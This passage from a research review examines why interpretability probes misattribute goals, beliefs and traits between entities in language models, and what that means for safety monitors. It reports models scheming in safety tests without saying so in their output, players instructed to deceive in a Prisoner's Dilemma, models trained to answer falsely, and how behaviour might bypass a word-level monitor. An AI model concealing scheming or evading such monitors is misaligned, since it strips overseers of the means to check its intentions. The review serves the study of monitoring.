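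Trained probes can be nearly perpendicular even when the stored roles are similar, so a low correlation between probe weights is weaker evidence that the roles are distinct than it seems. In the earlier example, with a role similarity of 0.6 and noise as strong as the signal, the best probes for the two roles have a cosine of 0.07, even though their leak is 0.37.

The current-entity slot's accuracy is better evidence against crosstalk. A probe in the noisy example would choose correctly between two goals only about 82 percent of the time. But the real probe was almost perfect with 15 traits, even at full stops where the previous character's trait was also readable.

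A probe that doesn't distinguish between the current-entity and prior-entity slots can report the wrong character's trait, even if the slots are exactly perpendicular. Suppose a text describes Alice as tall and then Bob as cool, and a researcher labels each full stop with every trait mentioned in the last two descriptions. For each trait, the probe may learn the sum of the current-entity and prior-entity directions. At Bob's full stop, "cool" then scores 1 because of the current-entity slot, and "tall" scores 1 because of the prior-entity slot. If the researcher assumes that the vector describes only Bob, they will falsely attribute "tall" to him. A wider vector would not help, because the probe is reading an accurate record of Alice that is already separate from Bob's.

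Bogdan and Lindsey warn of a similar mistake with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features without using labels. Researchers often name a feature from the text around the tokens where it is most active, but if the feature represents the previous character's trait, that text describes a different character.

### What the model does with the earlier record

To find out whether the model uses the record of Alice at Bob's tokens, Bogdan and Lindsey gave it lists of six characters with one short sentence each. Alice was tall, for instance, and Bob, who came next, was cool. For each of four questions, they ran 200 trials in which they changed either Alice's own tokens or the record of her at Bob's:

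| Question | Effect of changing Alice's tokens | Effect of changing the record at Bob's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | large | clear |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | no consistent effect | clear |
| Is anyone tall? | clear | almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | clear | none |

For the question about order, they patched in activations from a list in which Alice and another character had swapped places. Most of the effect at Bob's tokens came through the attention keys. This suggests that the model finds Bob by attending to tokens whose previous character is Alice.

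For the question about opposites, adding a vector that made the character before Bob "uncool" made the model more likely to report a conflict. This happened only when the vector was added at the input of the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Changing the attention keys and values did not have this effect.

The model therefore uses the earlier record to compare neighbours but uses Alice's own tokens to answer a direct question about her. This complicates a common check on probes. If a researcher edits what a probe reads at Bob's tokens and the model's answer about Alice doesn't change, the probe may still have read her trait correctly.

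Tang and colleagues found that when a text described an object being removed from a box, probes could read the removal at both the box's name and the object's word, but only the signal at the object's word affected the model's answer.

Tang and colleagues' probes on the final token also show that a vector can contain information about which objects were mentioned without containing the full set of bindings. Besides testing whether an object was in the queried box, they trained probes to detect whether the text had mentioned it at all. The probes for mention were highly accurate, but the probes for which box held each object were mostly wrong. A monitor that read only this token could reliably detect that someone has a certain goal but fail to identify who has it.

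### Two bindings on one word

Some sentences nearly force a model to store two bindings at one token. In each sentence of "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks," both subjects and verbs come before the object they share. Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 100 texts of this kind and asked four questions about each, one for every combination of person and verb.

The results were compared with those from two other wordings. One gave each fact its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food." The other put the object first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." With the object first, the model can store Alice's link to the food at her name and Bob's at his.

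With the original wording, Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Much larger open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1, also made frequent errors. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, and they improved substantially when the object came first. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled the original wording most consistently.

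Bogdan and Lindsey caution that even 75 percent accuracy would not show that a model can do the task. A model that stored only one of each object's two bindings would answer half the questions from memory and guess half of the rest correctly.

Crosstalk in a random code is unlikely to explain the failures, since a vector with thousands of dimensions can hold two bindings with little interference. The failures look more like missing bindings. The words before "food" are "Alice", "prepares", "Bob" and "consumes", and the same four words come before "drinks" in a different order. If a model added up these concepts at each object without binding them, both objects would receive the same sum and the model could only guess. This is an inference from the models' answers, because the experiment did not run probes on the sentences.

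Bogdan and Lindsey suggest three ways the newer models might succeed. The models could combine each person and verb into one vector and store both vectors at the object. They could put a person and the matching verb in the same slot. Or they could spread the two bindings over neighbouring tokens, such as "food" and the full stop after it. A model that reasons in writing can also avoid the problem by restating the facts in separate sentences.

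### Propositional probes

Most probes output only an attribute, so the researcher must decide which entity it belongs to. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a probe that also identifies the entity. Given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru," it produces the propositions LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru).

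The method first applies linear probes to every token to find names, countries, foods and occupations. Each probe has one direction for each possible value, such as Laos, and returns the best match, or nothing if no score passes a threshold. A joining step then assigns each attribute to the name whose token is most similar to the attribute's token. It compares only the part of the activations that contains the binding IDs, the labels that mark which words belong together.

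To find that part, Feng and colleagues erased the binding in texts about two people and looked for changes that would restore it:

1. They moved the IDs of both names to the midpoint between them, and did the same for the two countries. The model could no longer tell who lived where, so the right country received a probability of about 0.5.
2. They considered adding a small vector *x* to the first name and subtracting it from the second, and likewise adding and subtracting a vector *y* for the countries.
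3. They defined F(*x*, *y*) as the model's average probability for the right country after these changes. It should rise above 0.5 only if *x* and *y* work as matching labels.
4. They calculated the matrix *H* of second derivatives of F, with one derivative for each pair of components of *x* and *y*. If F is bilinear around its starting value, then F(*x*, *y*) = 0.5 + *x*ᵀ*Hy*.
5. They used singular value decomposition to rank the directions in *H* by their effect, and kept the strongest 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions.

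The similarity of two tokens is the inner product of their activations in these 50 dimensions, with more weight on the stronger directions.

Feng and colleagues tested the subspace on texts about three people. When they swapped two names' activations within its 50 dimensions, the model swapped the countries it assigned to those people. This worked even for the third person, although they had calculated the subspace only from texts about two people. When they instead used a subspace fitted by gradient descent to two-person texts, they could not swap the second and third people.

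The main experiments used Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text stated the country, favourite food and occupation of two people, six facts in all. The probes were trained only on template sentences. For harder tests, GPT-3.5 rewrote the facts as short stories and translated the stories into Spanish. The table compares the probe with asking the model directly. Overlap is the number of facts that appear in both the true and reported lists, divided by the number of different facts across the two lists.

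| Text | All facts right, probe | All facts right, asking | Overlap, probe | Overlap, asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Many of the errors on stories came from the name and attribute probes. In Spanish, for example, the food probe found the right set of foods in only 58 percent of texts. If the four probes' errors were independent, all four would be right in about 68 percent of the English stories and 35 percent of the Spanish ones. Compared with the table, these estimates suggest that the joining step then made a mistake in roughly a fifth of the English stories and a quarter of the Spanish ones.

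The joining step depends on the right subspace. With 50 random dimensions instead, the probe never got all six facts right, even on the templates, and its overlap fell to 0.33. A probe that gave all six attributes to the same person would have the same overlap, with three facts right and three wrong.

### Where the joining fails

The distance between a name and its attribute did not affect the joining step. Accuracy stayed the same when Feng and colleagues inserted phrases such as "a dedicated advocate who cultivates rare plants" after the name. Word order mattered more. The probe did well on four of the five orders tested, including "Alice and Bob live in France and Germany respectively", but failed on texts that introduced Alice and Bob as friends and then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former".

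Both countries were matched to the right people in only 44 percent of these texts. Matching by order alone would have scored zero, and random choices 25 percent. Feng and colleagues conclude that the subspace contains a mixture of order and true binding.

In 78 percent of the failures, or about 44 percent of all texts, the probe assigned both countries to the same person. This is close to the result expected if the probe assigned each country separately and was right two times out of three, since it would then get both right in 44 percent of texts, assign both to one person in another 44 percent and swap them in 11 percent. Requiring the probe to assign each person a different country raised its accuracy to 76 percent.

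These errors are false attributions to rival fillers, but the two countries are at separate tokens, so they need not interfere with each other inside one vector. The errors more likely arise because the labels the probe compares also reflect word order. A better estimate of the binding subspace might help, but the model's own labels may cause some of the errors. When questioned about a related sentence, "Alice, unlike Bob who lives in Germany, lives in France," the model failed almost completely because it tended to name Alice as both the first and the second person.

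The joining step also works less well when a text describes three people. Exchanging IDs still worked in these texts, but the similarity scores did not clearly separate the second person from the third. Feng and colleagues suggest that the 50 dimensions may include some unrelated to binding, or may miss part of the binding information. The unrelated dimensions could add noise to the scores without disrupting the exchange.

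An attribution can also be wrong because of a stereotype. Feng and colleagues wrote texts that gave people in stereotypically male or female occupations an explicit gender, then compared the model's answers with a probe based on the binding similarity between occupation and gender. Both were less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, but the probe was much less biased. They infer that the bias affects how the model binds the words as well as how it answers, so some of the probe's errors probably reflect the model's own bindings.

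In other cases the model answers incorrectly even though its internal representation is correct. When a template text began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers gave all six facts correctly in 7 percent of texts, while the probe was right in 98 percent. Feng and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly. Its answers then never contained a correct fact, but the probe's overlap with the truth was still 0.68, down from 0.78 before the training.

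### Reading the right binding when the model fails

In those experiments, the researchers deliberately made the model unreliable. Ravulapalli and colleagues studied mistakes that models make without such interference. Each of their texts listed eight entities with their obligations, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the entities. They drew new entity-obligation pairs for every text, so a model could not answer from general knowledge.

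The probe was a linear classifier with 25 obligations to choose from, trained on the residual stream at the end of the question. 200 texts were used for training, 200 for choosing the best layer and 200 for measuring accuracy. The baseline was 0.125, the accuracy a probe would get by identifying the eight obligations in the text and guessing among them.

On texts that the 14 measurable models answered wrongly, the probe beats this baseline by an average of 0.196 (95 percent confidence interval 0.101 to 0.296). A probe that detected the model's error could rule out the obligation the model chose, but picking at random among the other seven would raise its accuracy only to 0.143.

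The results varied widely between models:

| Model | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Across the 14 models, the probe tended to recover more of the failed bindings in models that were better at the task (rank correlation 0.63).

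A preference for certain positions in the list, such as the most recent pair, also cannot explain why probes score above the baseline. In the test where Ravulapalli and colleagues changed only the entity in the question, a probe with such a preference would give the same answer for all eight entities and be right once in eight. Actual accuracy ranged from 0.11 to 0.98 and was on average 0.371 above the baseline.

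A replication used separate code, four entity-obligation pairs per text and no random tokens. On texts that the model answered wrongly, the probe was right 47% to 80% of the time across eight models, against a baseline of 25%. A further test on four of these models changed the queried entity. The probe then predicted the new entity's obligation 73% to 87% of the time and the original entity's 10% to 13% of the time.

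*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib et al., 2026) reports a similar gap with just two pairs. Each text assigned one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with filler after each, and the model had to give KEY1's word. The filler repeated the competing word 12 times to provoke errors. When Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong word from about 50 candidates, a linear probe on the last layer found the right one 74 percent of the time with 256 filler tokens and 39 percent with 512. Chance is about 2 percent.

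This result is weaker evidence about binding, because the question was always about the first key. The probe could succeed by recognizing the first word in brackets, without using the link between that word and KEY1. Ravulapalli and colleagues ruled out this shortcut for their own probes by changing the queried entity.

Karim and colleagues also repeated the correct pair every 128 tokens. With 1,024 filler tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers in 400 trials. The model can evidently answer the question when the pair is close, so distance or the repeated competitor must have caused most of the failures.

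Because a probe can be right when the model is wrong, its confidence is a poor guide to whether the model's answer is correct. Ravulapalli and colleagues compared ways of telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The probe's confidence did no better than the model's own. Counting the probe's confidence as positive when the probe and the model agreed, and as negative when they disagreed, raised AUROC by 0.079. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty across all possible answers did almost as well without a probe.

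### Where the remaining errors fall

If crosstalk between similar roles caused the probe's remaining mistakes, its wrong answers should often be rival fillers, meaning obligations that belong to other entities in the text. Ravulapalli and colleagues do not report how many errors were rival fillers. Their main experiment would suit such a count, because 17 of the 25 possible answers did not occur in the text. That leaves 7 rival fillers among the 24 wrong answers, so if the errors were spread evenly, about 29 percent would be rival fillers.

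In the four-pair replication, after the queried entity changed, the probe was wrong at most 26.7 percent of the time in each of the four models and named the original entity's obligation at least 9.5 percent of the time. That obligation, one of three rival fillers, therefore made up at least 35 percent of the errors in every model, slightly more than the third it would receive if all the errors were divided evenly among the three. This suggests that rival fillers are common. But the result would mean little if the probe could choose only among the four obligations in the text, because every error would then be a rival filler.

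Even a high share of rival fillers would not identify the cause. The model may have retrieved the wrong obligation itself, in which case the probe's output would accurately reflect that mistake. Ravulapalli and colleagues found some evidence of this when they pushed activations toward the probe's answer. They intervened only when the probe and the model disagreed, which for Pythia-1.4B was 59 percent of the time. The two agreed on the other 41 percent of texts, but the model answered at most 30 percent of all texts correctly with the probe in agreement. In at least about 11 percent of texts, then, the probe and the model gave the same wrong answer, which is about one in six of the model's failures.

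The other experiments leave the same gap. Bogdan and Lindsey report how often the multi-slot probe was right, but not whether its wrong answers matched other characters' traits. Karim and colleagues do not break down their probe's errors either. Only the reversed word order test by Feng and colleagues shows where wrong attributions went, and there were only two people to choose from.

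## Whose goal, plan or belief

For a safety monitor, the most serious false attribution would be confusing the model with its user. A monitor that only lists active concepts could not show which of the two plans to deceive the other. Dawlah and colleagues ran their experiments on a readout of this kind, which translates a model's activations into words.

### A readout in words

The readout is called the Jacobian lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it as a way to see what a model is poised to say. The lens assigns a direction in the residual stream to every token in the model's vocabulary. To find these directions for one layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the stream at one token would alter the last layer's stream at that token and at every later one. They averaged the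 result over a thousand prompts to get a single matrix,

J = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*,

where *h* is the stream at the chosen layer. Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final stream into word scores, gives a score for every word. High scores go to words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later in the text.

Because only a few words are strongly active at a time, Gurnee and colleagues approximate each activation by a sum of at most about 25 word directions with positive weights. This sum is the activation's component in the workspace, which they call the J-space. It accounts for less than 10 percent of the variance in the activations but has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped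 that item for another within the workspace, the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. An equally large swap outside the workspace did so in 5 percent.

The lens also showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" in safety tests where the model's output did not mention its scheming. Gurnee and colleagues consider the lens useful for monitoring but not sufficient, partly because a well-practised behaviour might bypass the workspace. They also note that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three concepts are bound, and they leave open whether the workspace has any structure that binds them.

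*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports a replication of the core claims on Qwen3.6-27B, one of the three models Dawlah and colleagues used.

### Roles inside and outside the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues wrote 2,400 sentences about a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, and a driver and a passenger. The sentences came in groups of four, like this one:

- The doctor treated the nurse.
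- The nurse was treated by the doctor.
- The doctor was treated by the nurse.
- The nurse treated the doctor.

The doctor is the agent in the first two sentences and the patient (the one acted on) in the others, and comes first in one sentence of each kind. Word order alone therefore does not reveal the role. Other groups used constructions such as relative clauses. A linear probe had to determine the role of one of the nouns from the activation at the end of the sentence:

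| Model | Full stream | Outside the workspace | Workspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.587 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.975 | 0.949 | 0.573 | 0.589 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.574 | 0.590 |

Chance is 0.50. The workspace component here was a sum of up to 16 word directions, and the random subspace had 16 dimensions to match.

Crosstalk is a poor explanation for the workspace's low score. Each sentence has only two role-filler pairs. By the accuracy formula, a plain readout of a random code holding two pairs in 16 dimensions would choose correctly between two candidates about 98 percent of the time. A more flexible, quadratic probe on the workspace at the noun itself did not help either, scoring 0.522 for Qwen and 0.449 for Gemma-3-12B. The role information is in the stream, but almost all of it lies outside the part that the lens translates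 into words.

A sum of word directions could in principle encode a binding in its weights. If the "doctor" direction were always more active when the doctor was the agent, a probe could use that difference to identify the agent. The scores suggest that any such differences are slight or inconsistent.

For two of the models, the probe on the full stream was also more accurate than the model's own answers. When Dawlah and colleagues asked who had treated someone, Qwen gave the right noun 79 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for Gemma-3-12B and 99 percent for Gemma-3-27B-IT. In one of their examples, "doctor" still had a 27 percent probability after the sentence "The doctor was treated by the lawyer".

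### Removing and steering workspace directions

Probes show only what can be decoded, so Dawlah and colleagues also removed the ten most active word directions while each model read the sentence. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing them at the noun lowered accuracy on who did what from 99 to 74 percent. Accuracy on a control question, about which participant matched a professional cue, stayed at 92 percent. Removing random directions, or removing the word directions at the end of the sentence, caused almost no damage specific to binding.

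The damage appeared with three versions of the lens. One was the R-lens, which *R-lens: Making J-lens more faithful on early layers* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) describes as the same method with small changes to how it propagates derivatives backward through the network. Qwen showed no comparable loss. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy at the noun fell from 88 to 74 percent, but its control question was not matched closely enough in difficulty to show that the loss was specific to binding.

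It is unclear why Gemma-3-27B-IT differs. The model is the only one of the three trained to follow instructions, and it is larger than the other Gemma model. Its result is compatible with the probe's low score, because the model may need a component in the workspace to bind the noun even if that component is the same for agents and patients. For example, later layers might use the word stored there to look up who acted.

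In a third experiment, Dawlah and colleagues pushed the activation along a direction that made the model more likely to name a given noun as the agent. They used a binding score to measure how much a push changes the difference between sentences where the noun is the agent and sentences where it is the patient. The push shifted the answers of two of the models, but its binding score was about the same as that of a push along the direction for a noun that was not in the sentence, such as "chef".

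This null result is weak evidence, because the edits may have been too small. To test their strength, the researchers swapped "doctor" and "nurse" within the workspace, which should have changed the probability of the answer by at least 0.05. It changed by 0.0001 to 0.0048. Gurnee and colleagues had swapped at every token, whereas Dawlah and colleagues edited a single position in a single layer, which might explain the difference.

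### Probes on new noun pairs

A monitor needs to recognize agents it has not seen in training. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two noun pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 0.283 on the full stream, 0.281 outside the workspace and 0.320 inside it. All three scores are well below chance, so the probe's answers were mostly reversed.

It would be natural to conclude that the models have no general direction for "agent". But a linear probe could fail in this way even if they did. Under an outer-product code, exchanging the roles of the doctor and the nurse changes the vector by

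(*doctor* − *nurse*) ⊗ (*agent* − *patient*).

A probe trained on this pair learns weights along that direction. For the driver and the passenger, the corresponding change is (*driver* − *passenger*) ⊗ (*agent* − *patient*), and the probe's response to it is proportional to

(*doctor* − *nurse*) · (*driver* − *passenger*).

The roles contribute only a positive constant, so whether the probe transfers depends on the nouns. If the two differences are unrelated, accuracy is at chance, and if they point in opposite directions, the probe is consistently wrong. The probe can fail in these ways even when every agent has the same role vector. A probe that took the noun's vector as an input could use the shared role, but an ordinary linear probe cannot adjust its weights to a new noun.

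Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to the probing setup because it appeared in every part of the stream and in all three models. With only three noun pairs, an accidental relation between the nouns could easily affect all the results.

The noun's own token is a better place to look for a general agent direction, since the probe there only has to decide whether that word is the agent. On new pairs, accuracy at that token was 0.594 to 0.644 for the full stream and 0.510 to 0.524 for the workspace. The full-stream scores are better than they seem, because the noun's role is not always determined by that point. These models process text from left to right, so the activation at "doctor" is identical in "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The doctor was treated by the nurse". The probe must give the same answer for both, so it can be right on only one. If the other constructions work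 the same way, no probe at this token can exceed 0.75, and 0.644 overall corresponds to about 79 percent on the sentences in which the role is already determined.

The random 16-dimensional subspace transferred even better in Qwen, at 0.713 compared with 0.594 for the full stream. A probe with thousands of dimensions probably learns more details of the training nouns that do not carry over than a probe with 16 does. There seems to be a direction for agents in general, but training on two noun pairs does not find it well.

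Other evidence suggests that roles are not a dominant feature of these vectors. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the vectors that four language models computed for pairs of sentences. Similarity between the vectors reflected shared syntax more than shared agent and patient. They found little evidence of role information in any subset of hidden units, but some attention heads captured roles reliably across different syntax.

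### Characters' beliefs

Beliefs add a complication, because two characters can have different beliefs about the same object. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, wrote stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. They then asked what one of the characters believed a container held. In their main model, Llama 3 70B, the answer depends on ordering IDs, the labels that record whether something came first or second:

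1. The model gives an ordering ID to each character, container and drink.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the IDs of Carla and her container together with the ID of the drink.
3. A question about Carla brings copies of her ID and the container's ID to the last token. The model looks back for the token with matching IDs and retrieves the drink's ID.
4. It uses the drink's ID to look back again, this time for the word itself.

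To test this account, they replaced the activation at the last token with one from a second story, which mentioned the characters in the opposite order and had different drinks. The right answer was "coffee" for the original story and "tea" for the second. When they patched any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". The patched activation evidently indicated the first drink in the story, and the model looked up that drink in the original text. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea", so by then the activation at the last token contained the word.

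A probe for beliefs would therefore give different results at different layers. Up to about layer 52, the last token encodes only the believed drink's place in the order, so a probe trained to name drinks might learn very little. The two beliefs are also represented at separate words, which leaves little opportunity for crosstalk between them.

Some of the stories state that Bob can observe Carla's actions. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model then creates a visibility ID that links the two characters and uses it to retrieve information about Carla when it infers Bob's beliefs. In such a story, a probe that attributes "coffee" to Bob is right, because he saw Carla pour it. If the story states that he could not see her, the same attribution is false. A researcher who labels beliefs by who handled which drink would count some correct readings as crosstalk.

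### Two interacting agents in a small network

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, studied two agents that were simple random machines, each with a hidden state and each responding to the other's actions. A small transformer learned to predict the sequence of actions without seeing the hidden states. The "beliefs" in this experiment are the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to each machine's hidden state, which the researchers could calculate exactly. They are not one agent's beliefs about the other.

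Linear probes recovered the beliefs about both machines from the trained transformer's last layer, with an R² of at least 0.992. The two sets of beliefs occupied separate subspaces. When Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one machine with a belief from a different sequence, the network's predictions moved about 98 percent of the way to what they should be under the new belief. This steering worked less well for some of the pairs of machines they tried.

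Representing the agents separately takes fewer dimensions. If the first agent has R hidden states, and the second has S hidden states and X possible actions, recording the probability of every combination takes RSX − 1 dimensions, while separate records take R + SX − 2. With three hidden states each and two actions, that is 17 dimensions compared with 7. The saving grows with the number of agents.

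Separate records lose no information here because the network receives every action of both machines. If the initial beliefs about the two machines are independent, they remain so. Ehrlich and colleagues found that this independence can fail when the sequence merges different actions into one symbol. Similarly, a text might report that somebody deleted the files without naming the person. Evidence that Alice did it would also be evidence that Bob did not, and separate records for Alice and Bob would not capture that connection.

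### Goals and plans in language-model agents

Probes have also recovered goal-related information from language models that act, though usually with one agent at a time. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a text-based grid toward a goal square. They trained probes to predict what each square contained: the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe was 39.1 percent accurate and a small nonlinear network was 75.7 percent accurate.

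The nonlinear probe found 83 to 99 percent of the goal squares, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Even on the largest grids, its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the right square. This imprecision resembles the leak between similar roles, since adjacent squares presumably have similar codes, but the grid has only one goal. The imprecision may equally be in the model's own map. The agent's moves were optimal for the decoded map 82.5 percent of the time, including many moves that were wrong on the real grid.

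A separate probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5 percent of the time before the model reasoned in writing and 66.5 percent of the time afterwards. Longer plans were much harder to recover, with the first five moves all correct in only 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for guessing.

When the probe reads the activation also matters, because plans change during reasoning. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted the same model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. A probe that correctly reads an early preference will look wrong if the researcher labels the activation with the final move.

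Okcu and colleagues also found that a model can represent a fact without acting on it. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but moved into it anyway. Similarly, when Arghal and colleagues patched activations in one layer at the tokens where the probes worked, the agent's moves did not change.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) covers the closest case to agents with opposed goals. The researchers had copies of Gemma-3-12B play 30 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players could send messages, and the researchers instructed some players to deceive. Random errors reversed one move in ten.

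They trained a probe on the deceptive player's activations in 1,261 rounds where it had promised to cooperate. The probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 at separating rounds in which the player intended to defect from those in which it intended to cooperate. A classifier given only facts from the prompt, such as earlier moves, reached 0.76, and one given the message reached 0.65. However, the player meant to cooperate in only 25 of the rounds. The activations also came from the token at which the player declares its move, so the probe may have detected the choice between two words rather than an intention to deceive.

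The probe read only the player whose move it was. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not test whether it would respond to the opponent's intention, or whether a player's activations contain its estimate of that intention in a similar form. No published experiment appears to have tested whether a probe can identify which agent holds which goal when two agents in the same text have opposed goals. The evidence about Alice's and Bob's goals is therefore still indirect, and comes from experiments with countries, obligations and traits.

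### When the correct label is unclear

A correct attribution must identify the proposition and the attitude toward it, as well as the agent. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers need to identify a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or intending that something is the case. A list of active concepts can't distinguish "kill humans" from "don't kill humans", because "kill" and "humans" are active in both cases. The proposition alone is not enough either, because a system might represent a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about.

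An attribution has to link an agent, an attitude and a proposition, and the proposition may contain another agent. "Alice fears that Bob wants to delete the records" and "Bob fears that Alice wants to delete the records" contain the same concepts but differ in who holds each attitude. A probe can also identify the right agent but the wrong attitude, an error that crosstalk between two agents' goals would not explain.

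The grid experiments show how easily beliefs and goals get mixed up. The probe for the goal square decodes the goal's location, a fact about the grid that any observer could represent, so it does not establish what the agent is trying to reach. When Arghal and colleagues added a useless key to the grid, the agent picked it up in 17 percent of runs and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were toward the key, showing that something other than the official goal influenced its behaviour.

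Chalmers explains why probes are better suited to beliefs than to goals. Training a probe requires a correct label for each example. In an artificial world, a researcher can label a belief by checking whether the proposition is true, but labelling a goal requires independent information about what the system wants. Behaviour may not show which goal a system has. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of trying to win a tennis match and trying to win it by a certain margin, which can lead to the same play.

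For a character in a story, the text can simply state the goal. The difficulty is greatest when the agent is the model itself. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have the clearly labelled examples of strategic deception they would need to test a detector. They identify three problems:

- **Reflex or strategy.** Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may be producing a trained response without aiming to make Alice believe anything.
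- **Roleplay.** A model that plays a deceptive character may have no intention of deceiving anyone.
- **Changed beliefs.** A prompt can alter what a model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answer may still be honest.

Roleplay is the case most directly related to binding. Suppose the model plays a dishonest salesman, and its activations correctly link the deceit to the salesman. If the researcher has labelled the conversation as deception by the model, a probe will appear correct only if it confuses the model with the salesman. Training a probe on such labels would teach it to attribute the salesman's deceit to the model.

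Smith and colleagues suggest varying the situation to see what the behaviour depends on. A dog that whines at the door to play outside may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably not reasoning about what the owner believes. Researchers can similarly vary a model's prompt. They can also label only statements the model itself takes to be false, use its written reasoning, or train models to deceive on purpose. Smith and colleagues think that each of these helps but that similar doubts about beliefs and motives remain.

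Wrong labels limit how well a probe's error rate can measure crosstalk. If 10 percent of the labels in a two-way test name the wrong agent, a perfect probe will seem to make false attributions 10 percent of the time, even if the activations contain no crosstalk.

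## Tests that separate crosstalk from other errors

A researcher cannot tell from an error rate why a probe attributes Bob's goal to Alice, even when the labels are correct. To find the cause, the researcher has to change something that affects one possible cause more than the others and see whether the errors change.

### What each test predicts

The table gives the expected result when a probe for Alice's goal makes errors from only one cause. In the last row, the researcher replaces Bob's goal in the activation vector and leaves Alice's goal unchanged.

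| Test | Crosstalk | No stored binding | Record of another entity | Model's own mix-up | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped pairs | Output usually follows the swap | Same output for both texts | Output is the other agent's goal both times | Output matches the model's wrong answer | Output follows the cue |
| Higher load (K) | Errors rise gradually from K = 1 | Guessing from K = 2 | Errors begin at K = 2, then stay level | Errors rise with the model's | Errors already at K = 1 |
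| More similar roles (ρ) | Errors shift to the similar agent's goal | No change | No change | Errors may rise, with the model's | No change |
| Held-out entities | No change if roles are equally similar | Still guessing | Same wrong neighbour | Errors match the model's | Accuracy falls if the cue is a name |
| New queried entity | Output usually follows the question | Output ignores the question | Output moves to the new entity's neighbour | Output matches the model's answer | Output ignores the question |
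| Random subspace of equal rank | Chosen subspace does better | Chosen subspace does no better | Chosen subspace does better | Chosen subspace does better | Depends on the cue |
| Shuffled labels | Real labels do better | Both at chance on swapped pairs | Real labels do better | Real labels do better | Real labels usually do better |
| Quadratic probe | May improve | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |
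| Replacing Bob's goal | Alice's scores shift partly | As large an effect as replacing Alice's | Output becomes Bob's new goal | Probe and model change together | No effect unless the cue changes |

These predictions follow from the definitions of the causes. No published experiment appears to have run all nine tests on one probe.

The swapped-pairs test should come first because it takes the least work and shows whether the probe tracks binding at all. If the probe scores 50 percent, it doesn't, so its errors can't be crosstalk. The tests that vary load, vary role similarity or replace Bob's goal are the most useful for identifying crosstalk. The others mainly rule out alternative explanations.

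A load sweep can isolate crosstalk only if it changes nothing except the load. Huang and colleagues varied the number of colours and shapes in their images from one to seven each and measured how much binding a probe could recover from the image encoder CLIP. The recovered share fell as the numbers grew, to 47.7 percent with seven of each. But a larger set of colours and shapes also gives the probe more possible objects to distinguish, so crosstalk is only one possible explanation for the decline.

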